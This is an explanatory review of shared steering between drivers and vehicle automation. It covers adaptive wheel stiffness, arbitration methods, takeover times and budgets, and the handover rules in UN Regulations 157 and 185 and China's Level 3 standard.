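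Alternatively, the steering wheel can be soft in safe conditions and stiffen near the edge of the lane. In *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019) based the stiffness on time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to leave its lane on its present course. They calculated this time for a cone of possible courses, because drivers constantly make small changes of direction.

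Above two seconds, the stiffness was 0.0085 Nm per degree, the simulator's normal value. When the car reached the lane marking it was three times as high, at 0.0255. In between it followed part of a cosine curve:

Kₐ = 0.0085 + 0.017 × [1 + cos(π × (t + 2) ÷ 4)]

where t is the time to lane crossing in seconds and the angle is in radians. This gives about 0.0135 Nm per degree at one second and 0.019 at half a second, so the wheel stiffens gently at first. For a driver whose arms have a stiffness of 0.0255, α would fall from 0.75 to 0.5 as the car approached the marking. The stiffness does not rise any further beyond it, so she can still leave the lane on purpose.

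A symmetric version stiffened the wheel in both directions, while an asymmetric version stiffened it only towards the nearer edge, leaving the driver free to steer back to safety.

Fourteen people drove a simulated 7.3-kilometre road at 24 metres per second, with lanes that alternated between 3.6 and 2.2 metres wide. They drove it manually and with four steering-wheel settings: always soft, always stiff, symmetric and asymmetric. In wide bends, they were in conflict with the always-stiff wheel about 30% of the time, compared with 11% for the others. The always-stiff wheel also produced the highest average conflict torque on straights and in wide bends.

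The 2019 paper concludes that adaptive stiffness reduces conflict while keeping the safety benefits of a stiff wheel. The fuller statistics in the thesis by Zwaan and colleagues support the reduction in conflict but not the claim about safety. In the tenth of the drive when cars were closest to leaving their lane, the always-stiff wheel gave drivers no more margin than the always-soft one, so it had no safety benefit to keep. The symmetric adaptive version improved on the soft wheel in narrow bends, and both adaptive versions reduced the number of steering reversals on narrow roads. Drivers did not rate any of the four settings significantly higher than the others.

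The wheel may have resisted drivers too weakly for the experiment to reveal more. Even at the highest stiffness, holding the wheel 8 degrees off target would take only 0.2 Nm of torque. The software also assumed that people steer more steadily than they did, so it overestimated the time to lane crossing and stiffened the wheel too late. The symmetric and asymmetric versions produced stiffnesses only about 10% apart, which may be why they had similar effects.

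There was no traffic, and nobody had a reason to change lanes. This rule would also stiffen the wheel against a driver who pulls out to overtake, because her time to lane crossing falls just as it does when she drifts.

### Stiffness that follows the driver's grip

Software can also adjust the stiffness to the driver's behaviour. *Quantifying the performance of an adaptive haptic shared control paradigm* (Izadi and Ghasemi, 2022) tests this in a conflict where driver and automation both detect an obstacle but steer round it on opposite sides. Izadi's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Explainable Robots* (2022), gives the full design.

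Twenty-seven people drove a simulator at 13 metres per second. Each run had ten obstacles, and drivers had about three seconds to react to each. A sign told them which side to pass on and whether to grip the wheel firmly or loosely. At six of the ten obstacles, the automation's path passed on the opposite side to the one shown on the sign.

The software repeatedly chose the spring's stiffness and damping to minimise a cost with three parts:

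- the gap between the wheel angle and the driver's intended angle, multiplied by a weight w_driver
- the gap between the wheel angle and the automation's intended angle, multiplied by a weight w_automation
- a penalty for disagreement between them

Under the "assistive" rule the weights were 0.9 for the driver and 0.1 for the automation, and under the "active-safety" rule they were the other way round. The adaptive rule set them in five steps according to grip force. The firmest grip gave the driver 0.99 and the automation 0.01, on the assumption that someone holding the wheel firmly was in control of the situation. The loosest grip reversed these values. The collisions were as follows:

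| | Same side | Opposite sides, firm grip | Opposite sides, loose grip | All obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | 7 of 216 | 3 of 162 | 2 of 162 | 12 of 540 |
| Active-safety | 6 of 216 | 5 of 162 | 4 of 162 | 15 of 540 |
| Adaptive | 0 of 216 | 1 of 162 | 5 of 162 | 6 of 540 |

Izadi concludes that the adaptive rule performed best overall at resolving conflict while keeping the vehicle safe. The collision counts do not support this well, because the adaptive rule gained its advantage at obstacles where there was no conflict over which side to take. Where the driver and the automation disagreed, it led to six collisions, compared with five under the assistive rule and nine under the active-safety rule. Izadi gives the adaptive total as four, but the figures for the separate conditions add up to six. Five of the six happened with a loose grip, probably because the automation took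 over most of the steering while the driver was still trying to follow the sign.

Other measures were more favourable. The peak opposing torque was 14% lower than with the active-safety rule, though 8% higher than with the assistive one. The car also stayed closer to the centreline around the obstacles, deviating by an average of 1.5 metres, compared with 1.9 for the assistive rule and 1.7 for the active-safety rule.

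The software used a path that the researchers had prepared on the side shown by the sign, so it did not have to work out which side the driver intended to take. The results therefore concern arbitration when the driver's intention is already known, and a real car would first have to infer it. Grip is also ambiguous, because a driver may hold the wheel tightly when she disagrees with the automation or when a gust has frightened her. In the second case, this rule would reduce the help just when she could use it.

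### Negotiation as a game

When the automation stiffens the wheel, the driver can respond by stiffening her arms. In simulations by Zwaan and colleagues, this largely cancelled the change in wheel angle but increased the opposing torques. In the earlier example, the driver's target is 12 degrees and the automation's is 4. If both have a stiffness of 0.25 Nm per degree, the wheel settles at 8 degrees and each side applies 1 Nm. If both double their stiffness, the wheel stays at 8 degrees but each side applies 2 Nm.

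Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, can model this exchange. It treats the driver and the automation as two controllers, each with a cost to minimise. In a simple version, each cost combines the wheel's distance from that party's target with the effort of turning it:

driver's cost = q_d × (θ − θ_d)² + r_d × T_d²

automation's cost = qₐ × (θ − θₐ)² + rₐ × Tₐ²

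θ is the wheel angle, θ_d and θₐ are the driver's and the automation's target angles, and T_d and Tₐ are their torques. Each q is the weight given to reaching the target, and each r is the weight given to saving effort. If the tyres resist with k newton metres per degree, the wheel settles where T_d + Tₐ = k × θ.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of torques at which neither party can lower its own cost by changing only its own torque. Calculus gives the driver's torque at that point:

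T_d = [q_d ÷ (k × r_d)] × (θ_d − θ)

The automation's torque has the same form. Both behave like springs with a stiffness of q ÷ (k × r), so this game gives the same formula for α as at the start. Here, though, the stiffness comes from each party's priorities, so a party steers harder when it gives more weight to its path or less to effort. Practical controllers use more complicated versions that calculate costs over the next few seconds of driving.

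An equilibrium can be a bad outcome. Suppose the driver aims left of an obstacle and the automation aims right. If their stiffnesses are equal, the equilibrium is straight ahead, into the obstacle. Neither target includes the obstacle's position, so these costs don't push the two towards an agreement. Adding a large cost for a collision can create two better equilibria, one on each side of the obstacle, but the driver and the automation still have to settle on the same one.

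Izadi proposes handling conflicts between driver and automation through conventions, the habits that partners develop for settling them. In his simulations, each party has a cost function that combines weighted features of the driving task, and the weights represent how that party tends to behave. A learning program adjusts the automation's weights until the two reach a shared convention. This resolved a simulated conflict over which side to pass, but no human drivers took part. In a car, the software would have to estimate the driver's weights from her steering while she was also adapting to the automation. People also may not minimise a stable cost function, especially in the second or two before a collision.

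### Arbitration over whole manoeuvres

The corridor problem shows why some conflicts need to be resolved before they affect the steering. If the driver plans to merge behind a lorry and the automation plans to merge in front of it, no setting of α produces a sensible compromise, so one of them has to change plan.

*A cascade steering shared controller with dual-level dynamic authority* (2020) describes a controller with two levels. The upper level sets how much authority the automation has during a manoeuvre, and the lower level turns that setting into steering. The upper level uses fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true. One rule might be "if the risk of collision is high, give the automation more authority". If the risk counts as 70% high, the rule applies to that extent, so authority can shift gradually. The paper reports that the system assisted the driver through the test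 manoeuvre, which was overtaking.

Shifting authority gradually can prevent a sudden change at the wheel, but it doesn't give the driver and the automation a common plan. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*, the peer-reviewed paper behind JTEKT's system, adds a way to change the automation's plan. Its control system has three functions. "Interaction" lets the driver and the automation steer at the same time. "Arbitration" sets how the automation responds to the driver, depending, for instance, on whether the two should collaborate or compete. "Inclusion" adjusts the automation's planned path to account for the driver's steering.

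Inclusion could solve the problem of the car returning towards the roadworks, because the automation would have a new path to follow. It also allows the car to coordinate its other controls. If the driver steers to merge behind the lorry, the new plan can include slowing down, whereas changing only the steering torque would leave the automation accelerating. Shoji and colleagues caution that replanning a path responds more slowly than control at the steering motor. Using both gives the driver an immediate response at the wheel while the automation replans the path.

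The system does not decide when to collaborate with the driver and when to compete. The researchers assume that this choice has already been made, based on the traffic and the driver's condition. This choice is the hardest part of arbitration because it requires judging whether the driver's input is a useful correction or a mistake.

In tests on a real vehicle, several drivers could steer smoothly with the automation and with less effort. JTEKT, which is developing the technology under the name Pairdriver, has a commercial interest in that result. The paper's first author, Tomohiro Nakade, was a doctoral student at the Swiss university EPFL and a JTEKT researcher, according to the ETH Board's *Autonomous steering system keeps human drivers engaged*. He and Robert Fuchs, another of the four authors, also helped write the company's technical paper. An independent comparison with lane centring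 that switches itself off would be a stronger test of whether drivers stay more engaged.

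## Takeover requests: handing control back to the driver

In the steering conflicts described so far, the driver already had her hands on the wheel. When a takeover request arrives, she may be holding a phone and reading messages. The automation is still steering, but it has met or will soon meet a situation it cannot handle, and she has to start driving within seconds.

### From the chime to steady driving

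When the chime sounds before the roadworks, the driver goes through six stages:

1. She notices the signal and realises what it means.
2. She looks up at the road.
3. She puts the phone down, grasps the wheel and moves her foot to the pedals.
4. She works out what is happening: the lanes narrow ahead, a van is alongside, and she is going too fast for the bend between the cones.
5. She acts, by braking or steering.
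6. She stabilises the car, until her steering and speed are as steady as in ordinary driving.

The stages can overlap or change places. A frightened driver may brake before she has understood anything.

Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate control input, so it ends at the fifth stage. Researchers do not all measure it that way. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) explain that the international standard ends the interval at "the start of manual driving", which can be read in two ways. Some experimenters stop timing when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others wait for a conscious input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel.

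Liang and colleagues use the second reading, partly because drivers in two earlier studies took nearly the same time to get their hands and feet into place in different situations. That movement is close to a reflex. Easy and hard takeovers differ mostly at the fourth stage, which no sensor can observe directly.

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point at which the automation can no longer cope. It depends on the situation and the automation, not on the driver. Takeover quality is how well the driver drives after taking control: whether they stay in their lane, how hard they brake and how close they come to other vehicles. A driver with a time budget of seven seconds can respond in two and still steer into another vehicle.

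### How long drivers take

Takeover times are short on average but vary widely between studies. Zhang and colleagues (2019), cited by Liang and colleagues, analyzed 520 takeover cases from the literature and found a mean of 2.72 seconds. The means of the individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the overall average is a poor guide to any particular takeover.

Response times were shorter in real cars. Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and the average response time in their data was 1.14 seconds by the review's calculation. If the drivers were trained test drivers, as is usual in development vehicles, they expected to take over and probably responded faster than a customer reading messages would.

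Several things lengthen the response:

- **Traffic.** Körber and colleagues (2016) found that younger drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic, with at least 20 vehicles per kilometre in each lane.
- **Other activities.** In the same experiment, a phone conversation added between 0.14 and 0.38 seconds for the younger drivers. Liang and colleagues conclude that mentally demanding activities tend to delay drivers most.
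- **Age.** The evidence conflicts. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between younger and older drivers. Li and colleagues (2018) interrupted people who were reading, and the older ones took 4.33 seconds against 3.61 for the younger. The experiments also differed in urgency and in the type of signal, so either of those could explain the disagreement.
- **Fatigue.** The review separates fatigue from drowsiness, because an hour of watching nothing happen can wear a driver out without making her sleepy. It lists both among 23 influences on takeover time but puts no number on either.

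*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that long periods of Level 3 driving can cause fatigue. The automation may therefore contribute to the fatigue that makes its takeover requests harder to answer.

The type of signal also affects how quickly people respond. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019), people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual signal alone and 1.88 seconds to respond to a visual signal combined with vibration.

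Slow drivers matter more to a designer than average ones. Takeover times are usually skewed, with many quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. The younger drivers who were on the phone in dense traffic averaged 3.66 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.24. A driver two standard deviations slower would need about 6.1 seconds just to begin steering or braking.

### How much time the automation should give

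Many experimenters have given distracted drivers a time budget of 7 seconds. Gold and colleagues (2013) compared budgets of 5 and 7 seconds and found that drivers had a poor grasp of the situation even with 7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) thought that 7 seconds might be too short for most drivers in real traffic. In the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds.

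Drivers generally use some of any extra time they get. Wu and colleagues (2024) tested four budgets at 60 km/h:

| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Drivers given 3 seconds to take over responded fastest, but they had less than a second left to finish the manoeuvre. Wu and colleagues recommended 15 seconds.

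A very long time budget has a drawback too, because a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm and go back to her phone. Liang and colleagues therefore describe the relationship as an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time and then get worse. They present this as a qualitative pattern and do not say where the peak lies. Drivers' preferences also vary, and in a study by Yin and Pan (2020), elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

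Instead of one fixed budget, Liang and colleagues propose a sum:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time in which the driver completes the manoeuvre and steadies the car. In one estimate, made by subtracting the takeover times from the recommended time budgets in ten studies, the buffer averaged 6.0 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds. Roughly two-thirds of the recommended budget therefore comes after the driver has begun to act.

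That estimate is less certain than it looks, because in eight of the eleven studies in the table, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Experimenters who compared 4 seconds with 7 recommended 7, but might have recommended 10 if they had tested it. The 6-second buffer therefore partly reflects which budgets they chose to test. The sum is also slightly circular, since takeover time tends to grow with the budget.

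The automation can sometimes give the driver more time to take over by slowing the car. If roadworks are 250 metres ahead, a car travelling at 130 km/h reaches them in 6.9 seconds, while one travelling at 80 km/h takes 11.3 seconds.

### Why a quick response is not a safe one

Liang and colleagues report that drivers who have little time to respond to a takeover request take over faster but drive worse, because time pressure makes them overreact. For example, a driver who brakes hard as soon as she hears the chime has a short takeover time, but she risks a collision if there is a lorry ten metres behind her.

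Researchers do not agree on how to measure the quality of a takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in use, from lane position to comfort, and these can conflict. One common indicator is the minimum time to collision, the shortest time in which the car would have hit something if nobody had changed speed or direction. Gold and colleagues treated a long minimum as a mark of quality. Radlmayr and colleagues objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is unpleasant for them. Abrupt braking can also endanger whoever is following. An experiment that reports only takeover time, or only one measure of quality, can therefore make a hurried takeover look like a good one.

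### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

For Level 3 cars in Europe, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) fixes what happens after the request, which it calls a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the sequence is this:

1. **At once**, the car gives a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Any film or game on the car's own displays stops. Her phone, of course, does not.
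2. **Within 4 seconds**, the warning escalates. From then on it must include something she can feel, such as a vibrating seat or a tug on the belt, unless the car is stationary.
3. **After at least 10 seconds**, the automation begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, the stop that it performs by itself. Only a severe failure allows it to begin sooner.
4. **During the manoeuvre**, the car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s², which takes about 14 km/h off its speed every second. It may brake harder for a moment to rouse her, or if there is a severe failure.

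The automation keeps driving until the manoeuvre begins. It may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it. This gives the driver time to look around while the car keeps its lane.

If the speed stays constant for 10 seconds and the car then brakes at 4 m/s², the distance it covers is

distance = speed × 10 + speed² ÷ (2 × 4)

with the speed in metres per second. At 60 km/h this gives 167 + 35 metres, and at 130 km/h it gives 361 + 163:

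| Moment | Distance covered from 60 km/h | Distance covered from 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Latest escalation, 4 s | 67 m | 144 m |
| Earliest start of the manoeuvre, 10 s | 167 m | 361 m |
| Standstill | about 200 m, after 14 s | about 525 m, after 19 s |

The speed slightly more than doubles, but the distance grows by a factor of 2.6 because braking distance rises with the square of the speed. In both cases, the vehicle covers most of the distance while waiting for the driver to take over.

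The car has to choose the least risky stopping place it can reach, such as a hard shoulder. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, and they normally wait 3 seconds after the stopping manoeuvre starts before changing lanes. A slower system without this ability stops the car in its current lane. The driver can take over at any point before the car stops. The automation switches itself off once the car has stopped, and the driver cannot use it again until the engine has been restarted.

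### Planned events, unplanned events and failures

How much warning the driver gets depends on why the automation is asking.

A planned event is one the car knows about in advance, such as the exit where the driver leaves the motorway. The automation must make its takeover request early enough to complete a minimum risk manoeuvre before the car gets there. At a constant 130 km/h, that means at least 525 metres before the exit.

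An unplanned event is one the car has no advance information about, though designers expect such events to happen. The regulation gives road construction, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry as examples. The automation must make the request as soon as it detects the event, however close the event is. Roadworks already on the car's map would fit the definition of a planned event better, so the driver in the motorway journey could get a long or short warning depending on how recent the map is.

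Suppose the car detects the first barrier at 250 metres. At 130 km/h it would reach it in 6.9 seconds, about three seconds before a minimum risk manoeuvre may begin. The regulation therefore keeps the automation's other duties in force. The automation must still be able to stop for a blocked lane at any operating speed. If avoiding a collision would require braking of 5 m/s² or more, it must perform an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary. From 130 km/h, a stop at 5 m/s² takes 130 metres, so the car can still stop in front of the barrier if it has recognised the barrier correctly. Faded lane markings are harder to handle because they present no obstacle to stop for. Whether the car can keep driving for the full ten seconds then depends on how well the automation can follow the road without the markings.

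If a single sensor fails, the automation must issue a takeover request immediately, and the driver still gets at least ten seconds to take over. After a severe failure, such as loss of the braking system, the power supply or an essential control unit, the automation may start the manoeuvre at once. The failure may leave it unable to meet the regulation's other requirements, but it must still aim to make a safe handover possible.

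The driver of a Level 3 car may also have to act without any request. The definition in FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), taken from SAE's standard, requires her to be receptive both to requests and to evident vehicle failures that affect driving, such as a burst tyre. She may read her messages as long as she remains receptive to both.

These figures come from a version of Regulation 157 that took effect in January 2023. According to the Council of the EU, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations was due to consider amendments to nearly a hundred regulations, including this one, in June 2026. Many of those amendments adapt older rules to automated vehicles, and the amendment to Regulation 157 may do the same, but anyone designing to the 10-second limit would need to check it.

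### Checking that the driver is available

A takeover request is useless if the driver is asleep or in the back seat, so Regulation 157 requires the car to monitor her throughout the drive. If she unbuckles her belt or leaves her seat for more than a second, the car must issue a transition demand.

It is harder to establish whether the driver is able to respond. The car must detect at least two separate signs that she can, each within the last 30 seconds. These might include blinking, open eyes, a conscious movement of her head or body, or her use of a control that only the driver can reach. If the car detects fewer than two, it must warn her immediately. If she does not respond suitably within 15 seconds of the warning starting, the car must issue a transition demand.

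Suppose the driver shows both signs of availability and falls asleep a moment later. The car may treat her as available for another 30 seconds, warn her for 15 seconds, and wait 10 seconds after the transition demand before it begins to stop. In those 55 seconds, a car at 130 km/h would travel about two kilometres. These intervals are upper limits, and a manufacturer may choose a stricter check. The automation also keeps driving normally throughout, so the delay is dangerous mainly if an unplanned event occurs during it.

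Blinking and head movement show that the driver is awake, but not that she is ready to take back control. Someone absorbed in an argument by text message also blinks and moves her head.

The test for completing the handover is similarly limited, because the car can confirm that the driver has looked up and grasped the wheel, the second and third stages of the takeover, but not that she has understood what she is looking at. During a transition demand, the automation may switch off once she has taken hold of the wheel and the car has confirmed that she is attentive. Only one sign of attention is needed, such as a gaze directed mainly at the road ahead or a confirmed glance at the mirrors. She can also end the demand with a deliberate input to the controls while holding the wheel. The regulation allows steering support to fade out after the automation switches off, so the change need not be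 abrupt.

### The newer rules: Regulation 185 and China's standard

UN Regulation 185, which is not expected to take effect before late January 2027, divides automated driving features into two classes. AUTOCRYPT describes the division in the parallel Global Technical Regulation 26. Only the first class needs a fallback user, a person who resumes control on request. For this class, the system must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or nobody responds, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", which normally means a stop.

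The new rules take a different approach from Regulation 157. According to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the co-chair of the drafting group explained that they rely less on strict pass/fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale, and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. This approach suits a regulation that has to cover many kinds of vehicle and road, but it makes it harder for an outsider to know how many seconds a given driver will get to take over.

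Some governments already want the handover rules tightened. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted a set of change requests, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Among other things, they would:

- require the system to abandon the handover and stop the car if the user is not "suitably engaged" when the time available for the transition runs out
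- require stronger warnings if the user is not re-engaging as expected
- suspend films and other activities that the car provides as soon as the handover starts
- let the system give advance notice without starting the handover, so that the user can prepare
- require an automatic stop instead of a handover when too little time remains for a transition.

Regulation 157 has counterparts to the escalation, the blank screens and the stop when time runs out. The five proposers' request for these measures suggests that they thought the newer text left these points too open.

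Their definition of "suitably engaged" goes further than the older regulation, whose criteria are contact with the steering wheel and a gaze directed at the area relevant to driving. The proposers would replace wheel contact with being in a physical position to operate the controls, accept a gaze that moves between several relevant areas, and require that the user has responded appropriately to the transition. This last requirement comes closest to testing the fourth stage, understanding. Someone would still have to define an appropriate response for an empty straight road, where the driver should do almost nothing.

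Any change will take time. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide that also follows the United Nations work, reports that seven parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, proposed a plan in November 2026. The plan aims for interim draft amendments by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029.

China has issued its own mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the United Nations drafting group that the standard adds more detailed provisions to those in the draft global regulation.

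If the fallback user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the Chinese standard requires a minimum risk manoeuvre much like the one in Regulation 157. The car switches on its hazard lights, lets the user intervene and prevents her from reactivating the automation until she has restarted the vehicle. It should stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it should at least stop within its lane. The Chinese standard is stricter in that it requires every Level 3 system to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, whereas Regulation 157 requires this only of systems that operate above 60 km/h.

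蔺 (2026) reports in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* that the standard also requires a Level 3 system to monitor the driver's ability to take over. All three sets of rules are therefore based on the assumption that a car can assess whether a person is ready to drive.

### Predicting whether the driver is ready

An availability check looks for signs that the driver can respond at all. A readiness predictor would estimate how soon and how well she will respond. The adaptive time budget proposed by Liang and colleagues needs this estimate. If the predicted response time were 5 seconds instead of 3, the car could make its request 2 seconds earlier.

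This works best for planned events, where the car can choose when to ask. For an unplanned event, sensor range limits the time available, and if the car predicts a slow response, it can only brake sooner. Regulation 157 also requires the automation to wait at least ten seconds before it starts an ordinary minimum risk manoeuvre, so it can give a slow driver more time but cannot shorten the ten seconds for a quick one.

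Liang and colleagues compare the signals that a predictor could use. Traffic, road conditions and the state of the automation are well validated, and so are steering and pedal sensors that show whether the driver is physically ready. Heart rate and other bodily signs are promising but easily disturbed by movement. The review is inconsistent about cameras that track the driver's gaze. The text includes visual attention among the signals ready for use in cars, but the comparison table describes the evidence as still emerging and lists poor light and an obstructed view as conditions that can stop the camera from working.

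The well-validated signals from the wheel and pedals also tend to arrive late. A driver who is reading has her hands and feet off the controls, so the sensors there provide little information about her until she begins to respond. A car that has to decide when to make the takeover request needs an estimate of her state before then.

Azimi and colleagues used a driving simulator to test what drivers' readiness depends on. Each participant faced two types of hazard, a moving pedestrian and a crash scene, under three conditions: with no other task, during a conversation and while doing a memory task. The researchers recorded participants' driving, heart rhythm, skin conductance, blood flow in the front of the brain and self-rated workload.

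The type of hazard had the largest effect on takeovers. Takeovers for pedestrians were longer and more variable, while those for crash scenes were faster and steadier. The other tasks had smaller effects on how people controlled the car, and measures of their internal state varied less consistently with the tasks. A predictor based only on data about the driver would therefore have missed the main influence on the driver's response.

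The result does not show that distraction is harmless. Conversation and memory tasks occupy the mind but leave the eyes and hands free, so they are a weak test of the effect of reading a phone. Two types of hazard are also too few to predict the effect of a third. Regulation 157 limits automated driving to roads closed to pedestrians, so the cars it covers would rarely meet the harder of the two hazards. A longer manoeuvre is not always worse, since a driver watching a pedestrian may be right to take more time.

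In most of the groups that the review tabulates, takeover times had a standard deviation of about a second or more, so even an exact prediction of the group average would be wrong by a second or so for a typical individual. The buffer has to absorb that error, and drivers who take longer than predicted most need a longer buffer.

### Whether such a car needs a driver at all

Regulation 157 requires the automation to manage all situations, including failures, and to keep driving for at least ten seconds after it issues a takeover request. If the driver does not respond, it must stop the car as safely as it can. One objection to Level 3 is that a car that can do all this does not need a driver to keep it safe. The request only interrupts and hurries the driver, who may then make a mistake that the automation would not have made. On this view, manufacturers should skip Level 3 and build Level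 4 cars, which stop in a safe place without requesting a takeover.

The new United Nations rules lend this some support. Under a clarification that SAE proposed in April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), features with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe place once they leave the conditions they were designed for. On that reading, a car must be able to stop safely even when a driver is on board.

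A car that can stop safely by itself may still need a driver to carry on safely. Its automation may be able to hold its lane for ten seconds and brake, but not drive through two kilometres of cones. If a driver takes over, the car can continue its journey. Otherwise it stops on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on, or in a traffic lane if there is no hard shoulder, and either is a dangerous place to be on a motorway. Suppose that a fleet of cars reaches the limits of its automation 1,000 times and that drivers respond to 99% of the requests. The cars then stop by themselves 10 times, instead of the 1,000 times they would stop if they had no one to ask. Severe failures are a second reason to ask the driver, because the automation may then be unable to drive properly even for ten seconds.

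A defender of Level 4 can answer that the driver could take over after the car has stopped, with as long as she likes to look around. Because the car still has to stop, this answer is convincing where it can reach a service area or a lay-by, but weak where it can only stop in a live lane. Whether the car needs its driver therefore depends on how far the automation can still drive once it has recognised its limits. A car that can only brake in its lane needs her to take over, but if it can leave the motorway by itself, the takeover request could become optional, and she could decline it or stay asleep.

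## Sudden and gradual transfer of control

When the driver takes the wheel before the roadworks, the automation can stop steering at once or reduce its steering over several seconds. The argument for a gradual transfer assumes that drivers steer poorly just after taking over, that continued guidance through the wheel steadies them, and that they can feel how much of the steering they are doing and so take on more as the automation does less. If drivers could not feel this, they might leave the steering to a system that is about to stop.

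### Steering in the first seconds

The first premise has good support, although estimates of how long the unsteadiness lasts differ widely. *Highly Automated Driving* (Van Dintel, 2019) cites one study in which drivers needed 6 to 9 seconds after the takeover request to hold a steady position in the lane, and another in which their steering took up to 40 seconds to settle. These results may differ partly because the first study measured how much the car's position varied and the second measured rapid steering corrections. *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving* (Maggi, Romano and Carsten, 2020) gives a figure of up to 15 seconds, based on past studies.

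One cause is a change in speed since the driver last steered. Drivers need time to readjust their steering because a small turn of the wheel moves the car sideways much more quickly at 120 km/h than at 60 km/h.

If these estimates are right, a gradual transfer lasting four or five seconds would end before many drivers had regained steady control. It would also help only with steering. The force that keeps a driver in her lane does not warn her about a vehicle beside her that she has not noticed.

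### A four-second fade

The simplest fade depends only on time. In the blending formula, the driver's share α rises in a straight line between the start of the transfer, t_S, and its end, t_E:

α(t) = (t − t_S) ÷ (t_E − t_S)

Suppose the fade lasts four seconds, and the driver aims for a steering angle of 12 degrees while the automation aims for 4. In the table, the falling weight applies to a steer-by-wire car and the falling stiffness to a mechanically linked wheel. With the linked wheel, the virtual spring softens steadily from 1 Nm per degree to zero, while the driver's arms keep a stiffness of 0.25 Nm per degree.

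| Time | Driver's share, falling weight | Resulting angle | Driver's share, falling stiffness | Resulting angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0% | 4.0° | 20% | 5.6° |
| 1 s | 25% | 6.0° | 25% | 6.0° |
| 2 s | 50% | 8.0° | 33% | 6.7° |
| 3 s | 75% | 10.0° | 50% | 8.0° |
| 4 s | 100% | 12.0° | 100% | 12.0° |

With the falling weight, the automation dominates for two seconds and the driver dominates after that. With the falling stiffness, the automation dominates for three seconds, and the driver gains half of the control in the final second. A fade that is even in the software can therefore still feel sudden at the wheel. To make the driver's share rise evenly from 20% to 100%, the spring would have to soften quickly at first, to about 0.38, 0.17 and 0.06 Nm per degree after one, two and three seconds. Calculating these values requires an estimate of how stiff the driver's arms are.

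Gradual transfer also delays the driver's corrections. At 130 km/h, the car travels 72 metres in the two seconds before her share of control equals the automation's. If she has seen a cone that the automation has missed, she has to steer against its larger share for that distance.

Designers can also use a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve, which changes slowly at the start and end and quickly in the middle, or an exponential one, which gives the driver most of the control early. With all of these curves, the transfer follows a fixed schedule, so it continues whether or not the driver is coping. If she has one hand on the wheel and is still putting down her phone after two seconds, the automation has already handed over half the steering.

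### A fade that depends on performance

Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, propose a transfer that responds to how well the driver is steering. As in the steering game described earlier, driver and automation each have a cost to minimise. The software does not blend the two torques. It changes the weight that each player gives to staying on the path:

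driver's weight = α × driver's maximum weight

automation's weight = (1 − α) × automation's maximum weight

During the transfer, the adaptive function sets α from two errors, the car's sideways distance from a reference path and the difference between its heading and the path's:

α = 1 − min(0.5 + k₁ × sideways error + k₂ × heading error, 1)

The constants k₁ and k₂ set how much each error counts. The driver's share, α, is 0.5 when the car is exactly on the path. It falls to 0.2 if the weighted errors total 0.3, and to zero if they total 0.5 or more.

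The paper describes this function as depending on both time and performance, but time enters only through the start and end of the transfer. The driver's share cannot exceed one half until the transfer ends, when it jumps to 1. A driver who steers perfectly therefore holds half the control throughout and receives the other half at once. This is closer to shared control with a deadline than to a fade. (The paper's pseudo-code assigns the formula to the automation's share, which would reduce the help as errors grew. The text describes the opposite, so this is probably a slip in notation.)

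The function also counts any departure from the reference path as an error. If the driver swerves around a cone that is not in the automation's plan, her measured error increases, so the function gives her less control.

No person has experienced this takeover in a published test. Ten licensed drivers aged 23 to 32 steered manually along a set path in a simulator, and the researchers fitted a mathematical driver model to each one. They then simulated the takeovers on a computer, with the models changing lanes at 120 km/h to avoid an obstacle. Control passed from the automation to the driver model between the third and eighth seconds of a ten-second run. The abstract refers to "human-in-the-loop control scenarios", but the conclusion leaves tests of takeovers by real drivers to future work.

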